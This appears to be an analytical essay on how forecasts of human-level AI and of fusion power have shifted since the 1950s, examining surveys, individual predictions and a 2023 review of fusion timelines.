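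| More | 2006 | Matching human imagination | Perhaps never | Very unlikely |

Moravec's forecast is easy to misdate. *Rise of the Robots* first appeared in Scientific American in December 1999 and already contained the sentence about 2040. The magazine reissued it online in May 2004 and printed an updated version in 2008. The forecast puts human-level robots 41 years away from 1999, 36 from 2004 and 32 from 2008, so a reader who knows only the last version will think Moravec's horizon was close to the thirty years in the joke.

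The 2008 version was only partly new. The laptop in *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) ran at more than 500 million instructions per second, and the 2008 version replaced it with one about twenty times faster. But it kept the forecast that human-sized robots with lizard-like minds would appear by 2010, by then only two years away. The 2040 date was older still, because Moravec had already given it to Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995). The line under the article's headline gives 2050 for robot brains that begin to rival human intelligence, so even a careful reader could take two different dates from the same page.

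Readers can also mistake later statements for views held around 2005. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, both took part in Kruel's interviews. Their answers are evidence of their views in 2011 or 2012, not in 2005. At AI@50, Nilsson said only that there were many routes to the summit.

A change in what a forecaster is predicting can look like a change of mind. Hans Moravec's 1988 book forecast when computers would have enough power for human-level AI. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to have it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. His later date of 2040 was for a finished robot. The two forecasts are compatible, since someone would still have to write the software and build the machine. In late 1999 the online post *Re: Hans Moravec* complained that he had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years since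 the book, which would be a slip rate of between 0.9 and 2.7 if both forecasts were for the same thing.

Predictions of "never" also have to be read carefully. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that modelled computer memory on the brain, told IEEE Spectrum that the singularity would never happen, by which he meant a runaway process in which intelligent machines rapidly design ever more intelligent ones. He still expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, and thought it might happen quickly. Hofstadter's estimate of two centuries was also for a singularity, so it does not show when he expected a machine merely to equal a person.

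Even a short paraphrase can remove the speaker's doubts. In the same special report, the journalist John Horgan wrote that, according to Vinge, the singularity would happen "no later than 2030". Vinge had said that, barring a catastrophe, he would be surprised if it had not happened by then. Someone who says this might still give a later date about a 10% chance.

Kurzweil's bet suggests only that he thought success by 2029 more likely than not, because bets under this scheme are always at even odds. He might have put the chance at 55% or at 95%. The title of his 2006 talk referred to reasons to be "confident", which points towards the higher figure. The title also gave a rounder period, a quarter of a century, which ends in 2031, two years after the date in the bet. That would make his slip rate 0.5, but he had probably not changed his mind, because 2029 is within a quarter of a century of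 2006.

Researchers sometimes deny having said the words attributed to them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied it and later said the quotation was "made up". Others who had dealt with the journalist also accused him of inventing quotations, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky recalled that his view at the time was like McCarthy's, with a range of four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, so Minsky's account of his 1970 view is also uncertain.

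## Plotting seventy years of AI forecasts

Forecasts of how far away human-level AI is have changed over time. Around 1960, the best-known forecasters predicted it in about twenty years. In the surveys of 2005 to 2009, the median answers ranged from 31 to 80 years. Since 2016, researchers answering an identically worded question have given earlier dates. In November 2026, one group of forecasters gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

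A graph makes it easier to see how predicted dates change. The horizontal axis shows the year of each forecast, and the vertical axis shows the date it implies. If everybody always says "thirty years", the points lie on a line that rises one year for every year it moves to the right, and the predicted date never gets closer. If forecasters keep predicting the same date, the line is flat. If the line falls, the predicted wait is shrinking by more than a year each year.

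### Forecasts from 1957 to 1970

Muehlhauser found the original sources of many early forecasts and read them in context. Among the people he quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good comes closest to the forecaster in the joke. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 for a machine able to design better versions of itself. By 1970 he expected such an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

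Good's predicted date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, a slip rate of 2. But his horizon was 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, so anyone who asked him occasionally over that period would have heard about twenty years each time.

Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", which puts the date at 1980. American Heritage gives 1985, probably by counting the twenty years from a book Simon published in 1965. Plotting both dates as separate forecasts would give a slip rate of 1, even if Simon never revised his forecast.

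Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate this forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This does not strictly contradict the famous sentence, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a task that a machine does better, provided the machine's lead is smaller in that task than in others. But Simon also expected people to still be controlling earth-moving equipment in 1980. Listing his forecast as "human-level AI by 1980" omits these details.

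In an earlier talk, in 1957, Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date for human-level AI. He dated only his forecasts of narrower feats, including a computer becoming world chess champion within ten years, which actually took forty.

Minsky's forecasts were similarly loose. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he forecast that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation", which means the 1990s if a generation is 25 to 30 years.

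The 1970 Life article quotes Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, a forecast he disowned. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also wrote that other researchers found this timetable wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years". Given the doubts about Darrach's quotations, the 15-year figure is no more reliable than Minsky's, and both need a warning if they appear on the graph.

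Some prominent scientists were doubtful at the time. In a 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that AI had better prospects than he supposed. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that any takeover by machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. Pierce and Shannon don't appear on the graph because they didn't name a year. Muehlhauser also found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

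### The 1972 survey

Asking a whole group of researchers gives a rather different picture from quoting the boldest of them. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

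The median answer therefore falls between 20 and 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022. Even at the end of a period famous for its optimism, more than 40% of these researchers thought human-level AI was over 50 years away.

Little else is known about the poll. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran it. Published figures for the results differ. Müller and Bostrom, working from Michie's graph, printed 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. Those numbers add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people rather than percentages. As shares of 62 people, they come to 29% for 20 years or less, 31% for 50 and 40% for more than 50, which is close to Muehlhauser's figures.

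Michie cautioned that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that for the time being one could only record "samples of subjective opinion". *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from an intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. By then opinion seems to have become more pessimistic. In 1972, 42% of respondents put human-level AI more than 50 years away, whereas at AI@50 in 2006, 81% of voters said it was more than 50 years away or would never happen. The two surveys differ too much to calculate a slip rate from them. AI@50 asked about simulating "every other aspect" of human intelligence, which is harder than showing intelligence at an adult's level, as the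 1972 question required, and the published 1972 results have no category for "never".

### A collection of 95 predictions

Individual forecasts might fill the gap between the surveys. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

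Armstrong converted each forecast into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer where a source reported several. Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" could mean either a range or a deadline, so he read extracts from the sources and decided case by case.

The dates disagree widely. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts are common, and seven forecasts fall after 2100. But the study became well known for a cluster of forecasts that put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These came from 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts, or 34 of the 95 (36%) in total. Armstrong and Sotala found no such support for the rival theory that forecasters expect AI towards the end of their own lives.

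A cluster like this does not show that the predicted wait for AI has stayed the same. The count pools forecasts from six decades, so it would look the same whether people had said "twenty years" in every decade or most of the forecasts had come from one. The 15 failed forecasts, most of them from before the AI winter, have a similar spread, which is some evidence about earlier periods. But that group is biased towards short horizons, because a forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was less than 42 years.

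Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, then found a more basic mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. 62 forecasts had that entry, exactly the number of experts in the study. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have misread the column, and both accepted that the finding rested on an error.

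In practice, the label "expert" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons, together with non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks, Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Ben Goertzel, a co-organiser of the AGI-09 survey, counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist from Life, counted as an expert.

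The finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions therefore does not hold. This also removes much of the case that both groups used the same habits of thought, which was one reason to suspect that today's forecasters know no more than those whose predictions failed.

Armstrong recounted the forecasts after dividing the people into four groups, and Grace published the results:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
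|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought every group except the last still clearly tended to choose 10 to 25 years. The evidence is thin for ordinary AI researchers. Grace did not give the group sizes, but 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts would produce all of these percentages. If those sizes are right, the 27% represents six forecasts, and changing one forecast would move the figure for "others" by more than twelve points. The new range is also wider than the old one, which covered only ten years.

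The cluster remains clearest among general-AI researchers and futurists, the two groups with the most reason to expect AI soon. The wide disagreement also remains, regardless of who counts as an expert. But the collection cannot settle whether the predicted wait for AI stayed constant. Over a third of the forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted came from Kruel's interviews, and those points fall almost in a vertical line on the graph. There are nearly no forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, the decades that would matter most for testing "always".

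### Surveys that can be compared

Measuring a slip rate properly requires asking similar people the same question at least twice. The surveys of the early 2010s only partly meet this requirement.

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference in Oxford. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 answered. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

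The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. The survey was answered by 65% of the people who had attended AGI conferences, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI authors and 10% of the members of a Greek professional association. As a result, AGI conference attendees, the group with the earliest median forecast, supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

Some sceptics refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the other non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

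Surveys at the AGI conferences allow one rough comparison over time. In 2009, the median attendee surveyed gave 2040 as the date when AI would pass the Turing test. In 2012, the median attendee gave 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom thought would very likely include that ability. The median date stayed the same, so the slip rate was 0 and the horizon fell from 31 years to 28. If the second milestone was harder than the first, attendees had become slightly more optimistic.

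*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave a much later date. In 2016, Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061. Grace and colleagues had changed the definition to machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and wrote that the easier definitions in earlier surveys should produce earlier dates. A slip rate from 2040 to 2061 would therefore largely measure the change in definition, and researchers had not necessarily become more pessimistic since Müller and Bostrom's survey.

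This is the survey whose two wordings gave answers more than 75 years apart. The second wording asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast for it was 122 years. If AI research counts as a task, the answers were inconsistent in another way too. Respondents gave 45 years for automating every task, but their median for automating AI research was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America.

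Forecasts also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had taken it in North America. A later survey with a larger share of respondents educated in Asia could therefore give an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers using a different definition, which required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks, judged against the median person paid to do each one. The respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060.

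The best series comes from Grace's team, which repeated its 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts lists the same two definitions for the 2023 survey as for the first. The horizons for a 50% chance are:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years (2061) | 122 years (2138) |
| 2022 | 38 years (2060) | 142 years (2164) |
| 2023 | 24 years (2047) | 93 years (2116) |

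The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved one year earlier over the six years from 2016 to 2022, a slip rate of about −0.2. It then moved 13 years earlier in the next year, a slip rate of −13. Over the whole period the rate was −2. The date moved two years earlier for each year that passed, so it came three years closer.

The forecasts for every occupation were less steady. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the following year. The slip rate was about −3 for the whole period but above 4 for the first six years. Someone who looked only at that question in 2022 would have concluded that the arrival of AI was receding much faster than the one year per year implied by the joke, although the date from the same team's other question had barely changed.

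Part of the movement may come from the method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The respondents also changed, because each survey went to researchers who had recently published papers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) warns that a change in a group's forecast "might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting".

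Readers can also introduce errors. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2023 survey's date of 2047, but when discussing the effects of wording it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of the milestone, AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. The 2023 respondents were predicting a much harder achievement, so they may well have been more optimistic than the earlier group. But anyone who relied on the review could compare the earlier survey's 2040 with 2047 and conclude that the date had slipped by seven years in a decade.

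### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's regular panel. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and people in industry, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-range questions. The institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

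The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. Before asking for dates, the institute asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%.

Leaving out the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Assuming success before 2100, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held both views, and also the median view that success before 2100 was 80% likely, would put the actual chance at 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% about halfway between those dates, in 2057 or 2058. That is 31 or 32 years away, close to the joke's thirty, while 2050 is only 24 years away.

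Half the panel could also agree only some time after the system is built, particularly if people argue about whether it meets the standard. The 2050 date is therefore not comparable with the 2047 date from 2023. The newer question leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should make the milestone easier to reach, but it also requires half the panel to agree that the milestone has been met, which the earlier surveys did not.

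Other forecasters expect AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, invited the public to predict AI developments in 2025. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants' median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Participants chose to take part, so their views probably differ from those of researchers in general.

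The group's own dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, the dates were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

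A larger change followed on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could have the best human team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

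Kokotajlo had moved his date at least a year earlier in under three months, a slip rate below −4. Such a rate cannot last long, because the forecast date would soon reach the present. The immediate cause was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

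Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the probability of so large an effect by November was below 4%. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be wary of the revised dates, which come partly from adjusted versions of the same model. The forecasters published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

The AI Futures Project's forecast differs most from the surveys on AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The AI Futures Project now expects a more capable AI than that in 2027.

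Recent experience counts against the slower forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Still, a group that underestimates progress over the next year could be right about 2050 if the last few human abilities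 prove much harder to automate than the rest.

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of a changing sample. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks forecasters who have given several dates, and their dates have moved in both directions. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved earlier. In 2025 all but one of the forecasters who changed their dates moved them later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who changed moved earlier again. The author picked forecasters with strong track records, so they do not represent the whole field.

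### Retreat, then approach

The table below lists the main points on the graph. The surveys of 2005 to 2009, which had horizons of 31 to 80 years, belong between the fourth and fifth rows.

| Forecast | What people dated | Horizon | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years | 1979 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can | Up to 20 years | By 1980 |
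| Good, 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 24 years | 1994 |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | "Intelligence at adult human level" | 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 39 years | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 27 or 28 years | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 45 years | 2061 |
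| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 41 years | 2060 |
| Grace's team, 2022 | Same as 2016 | 38 years | 2060 |
| Grace's team, 2023 | Same as 2016 | 24 years | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | 24 years, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | About 1 year | Around the end of 2027 |

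Between about 1960 and the mid-2000s, AI forecasts seem to have grown more distant. The predicted dates moved from around 1980 to the middle of the twenty-first century, and the typical horizon lengthened rather than staying at twenty or thirty years. This evidence is weak because it combines forecasts from a few famous individuals with surveys that had different questions. Some of the apparent lengthening also comes from the fact that the views of people like Pierce and Shannon enter the record only later.

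Since 2016 the forecast horizon has shrunk, and the evidence for this period is better because Grace's surveys kept the same wording. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a horizon of 45 years. If that horizon had stayed constant, as in the joke, researchers in the 2023 survey would have given a date of 2068, but they gave 2047.

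## Plotting the fusion forecasts

Fusion, unlike AI, has had government plans with target dates for the same kind of plant since the 1970s. In 1980 the United States aimed to have a demonstration plant in about 20 years. Government advisers estimated 35 years in both 1990 and 2003. The dates have moved much less since then, and by 2022 a typical forecast was for about 2040.

### Early promises

Bhabha's 1955 forecast was less definite than most retellings. A booklet from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2008), quotes him telling a conference in Geneva that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought it highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative.

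According to a page on the IAEA website, Bhabha was right "in some sense". By the mid-1970s, researchers had confined a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms separate into nuclei and electrons, and had detected neutrons from fusion. They did this in tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers that hold the plasma with magnetic fields. But Bhabha also said that the new method would solve the world's energy problem forever, which no laboratory experiment could do, so 1975 appears on the graph as a missed date for useful power.

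Other experts were more cautious, even then. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. At the next Geneva conference, in 1958, the British physicist John Cockcroft agreed with a colleague that it might well take ten years to get as much energy out of a plasma as went in. He thought it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. On that timetable, nobody would know before 1978 whether such a plant could work, let alone have one running.

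In February 1968 David Rose told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. This put fusion power 25 to 35 years away, between 1993 and 2003, and the magazine's headline was "Power within 30 years". Temming (2018) revisited the forecast in the same magazine, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, and reported that optimistic estimates put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. The most optimistic date had moved from 1993 to 2040, or 47 years in the 50 years between the articles, a slip rate of 0.94.

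The dates slipped unevenly over that half-century. Three years after Rose, the Californian physicist Richard Post (1971) wrote in *Fusion* that he expected the first applications in the 1980s and thought the economic side would be "in full swing by 1990".

Post had a technical reason for optimism. Through much of the 1960s, ring-shaped experiments had seemed to follow a rule called Bohm diffusion, under which a plasma leaks away faster as it gets hotter, and stronger magnets help only a little. Then a tokamak in Moscow held a plasma at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, far longer than the Bohm rule predicted and within a factor of three of the theoretical ideal. Post pointed out that confinement time grows with the square of a machine's size, so builders could make up a shortfall with a bigger machine. Making up a factor of three would require one about 1.7 times as large.

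A reactor would need a temperature of about 100 million degrees and would have to hold its plasma for a few tenths of a second to a second. The Moscow machine therefore fell short by a factor of ten in temperature and ten to a hundred in time. Post's dates depended on the next five years of physics going well and on budgets growing. He also warned that no decisive experiment had yet shown fusion to be feasible. According to OODA Loop's *Fusion, forever the energy of tomorrow?*, he labelled his chart "An Optimist's Fusion Power Timetable", a qualification that is lost when people quote only the year 1990.

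### Official American dates

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan to have a demonstration plant by 2000 if the government built a series of test machines on time. Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980) set a national goal of a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The plant had to be large enough for engineers to scale its parts up to commercial size, but it did not have to compete on price.

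Congress stated in the same law that this pace would require fusion funding to double within seven years. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). Stephen Dean, who wrote the 1976 plan, recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried out the law's provisions.

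The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee set a target of 2025 in its 1990 report, calling the programme aggressive but the goal "reasonable and attainable". *A Plan for the Development of Fusion Energy* (2003), by FESAC, the committee that advises the Department of Energy on fusion, set out a route to a demonstration plant within 35 years and commercial use by the middle of the century. In 2021 the US National Academies listed the steps needed to have a pilot plant running by 2040.

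| Year | Who set the date | First electricity | Horizon | Slip rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Energy Research and Development Administration | 2000 | 24 years | |
| 1980 | U.S. Congress | About 2000 | 20 years | 0 |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | 2025 | 35 years | 2.5 |
| 2003 | FESAC | By 2038 | 35 years | 1 |
| 2021 | National Academies | 2040 | 19 years | 0.1 |

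Between 1980 and 1990, the official date for a demonstration fusion plant slipped by 25 years, so the plant was 15 years further away at the end of the decade than at the start. From 1990 to 2003 it stayed 35 years away, much as in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. The date has barely moved since 2003, although it is now for a pilot plant, which may be a smaller undertaking than the demonstration plants in the earlier plans.

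All these dates are targets, which planners may set early to encourage effort. The first three also depended on test machines that the United States did not build, so they are conditional forecasts. Governments do not always adopt published plans as policy. In 2004, a year after the 35-year plan, Dean wrote that under current policy there was "no timetable for fusion".

### "Within 30 years"

In the mid-2000s, several people gave the joke's figure as a serious forecast. McCracken and Stott wrote in a 2005 book on fusion that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. A 2006 article in a magazine for science teachers gave the same figure. The book's 2012 edition also said "within 30 years", which moves the implied date from 2035 to 2042, a slip rate of 1. This may only mean that nobody updated the sentence.

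Llewellyn Smith and Cowley (2010), two leaders of British fusion research, also gave thirty years in *The path to fusion power*. They wrote that the challenge was to make fusion work reliably and economically on the scale of a power station, and argued that doing so in that time would take an "aggressive" programme known as the Fast Track.

### The review of 45 publications

The most thorough attempt to measure the trend is the 2023 review by Takeda and colleagues. They searched three academic databases for terms such as "fusion energy" combined with phrases such as "years away", and followed up references in the results. They found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022, including journal papers, government reports and magazine articles.

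They took from each publication a statement of how many years away fusion was, using the middle of any range. They sorted the statements into those about first electricity, meaning a demonstration plant or equivalent, and those about commercial plants, relying on context where the wording was unclear. There are 23 entries for first electricity and 26 for commercial plants, with some publications counted in both.

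Takeda and colleagues then fitted a straight line and a curve to each set. They concluded from the curve for first electricity that fusion had been 19.3 years away thirty years earlier, 28.3 twenty years earlier and 27.8 ten years earlier, and was now 17.8 years away. Counting back from 2022, the last year of the data, gives these implied dates:

| Year | Horizon on the fitted curve | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous ten years |
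|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

The forecasts fit the joke that fusion is always thirty years away only from 2002 to 2012. Before then, the predicted date moved later by more than a year each year, and afterwards it stayed the same. The horizon peaked at 29.2 years in 2006, when the slip rate was exactly 1, meaning that the predicted date was moving one year later per year. The joke was a fair description of the forecasts at that time. For commercial plants, the horizon peaked earlier, in 2001, at 53 years.

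Takeda and colleagues declared the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking". Their own data support a weaker conclusion.

### Checking the entries

Of the 26 entries for commercial plants, 11 are versions of the joke or of the complaint behind it. One comes from a 2011 book that mentioned the idea that fusion is always 50 years away in order to dispel it, but it appears in the data as a 50-year forecast. Takeda and colleagues included such remarks deliberately, reasoning that writers who repeat the joke choose a number that reflects their own expectations. But people often repeat a joke with the number they first heard. The search was also likely to find such entries because "always years" was one of the search phrases.

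Without the 11 jokes, the commercial horizon falls faster, by about six years per decade instead of the published 4.3. However, only 15 entries remain, and they are so scattered that the trend could easily be due to chance.

The coding misrepresents some of the other entries. The journal version of Dean's history appears as a 2005 forecast of first electricity in 20 years, but Dean was describing a past target of 2025, set by the 1990 committee. Dean also wrote that "some believe" commercial fusion is another fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues entered this once as 50 years and once as 70, apparently by adding the 50 years to the 20.

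Another entry lists 2035 as the date for first electricity, but that was the expected date of the first sustained fusion reaction, which an experiment can achieve without generating electricity. A third entry records a 2021 article about companies promising commercial reactors in the 2030s as a 19-year forecast of first electricity. That puts first electricity in 2040, after the decade the companies named.

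### Checking the trend

On the straight lines, the horizon for first electricity shrinks by about 2.5 years per decade and the horizon for commercial plants by 4.3. As slip rates, these are 0.75 and 0.57. (In one sentence of the article the two slopes are the wrong way round, but the next sentence and the table of results have them right. Recalculating the slope for first electricity from the published entries confirms the table.)

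Neither trend line is statistically significant. If the predicted wait for first electricity had stayed the same over the years, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 21% of the time. For commercial plants, the figure is 17%. The trends therefore don't rule out the joke that fusion is always thirty years away.

The curves fit better than the straight lines. The curve for first electricity accounts for 34% of the variation between entries, compared with 7% for the straight line, and a fit this good would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the horizon changed, but weaker evidence for the particular history in the table above.

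Takeda and colleagues describe both curves as cubic, but the one for first electricity is a parabola. A parabola that rises to a peak must fall just as steeply on the other side, so it cannot level off. This one starts from zero in about 1981 and returns to zero in 2031. The starting point implies that forecasters in 1981 believed fusion power had already arrived, although Congress had just set a target twenty years away.

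The early part of the curve has almost no data behind it. Only one of the 23 entries for first electricity dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". Refitting the parabola without that entry still gives about 18 years for 1992, but this figure comes from the shape of the curve, since no forecast from before 2000 remains in the data.

The data omit the 1990 committee's plan, which put a demonstration plant 35 years away, whereas the fitted curve gives about 16 or 17. Adding that one forecast raises the horizon for 1992 from 19.3 years to about 26 and cuts the first slip rate in the table from 1.9 to about 1.4. The official American dates show that forecasters became more pessimistic at some point after 1980, but the review's data are not enough to determine how quickly.

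The evidence for the recent improvement is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the curve. The five entries for first electricity from 2004 to 2006 have a median horizon of 30 years, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 have a median of 19. The implied date moved from about 2035 to about 2040 in sixteen years, a slip rate of roughly 0.3. Removing the doubtful entries from either group hardly changes the medians. The official American dates also suggest an improvement.

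European dates have held up less well. The 2012 European roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, but by 2019 the head of the European programme expected the demonstration plant to start operating in the 2050s. Some of the improvement in the review's figures may also come from a change in sources, since several of the latest entries report private companies' plans and none of the entries from 2004 to 2006 does.

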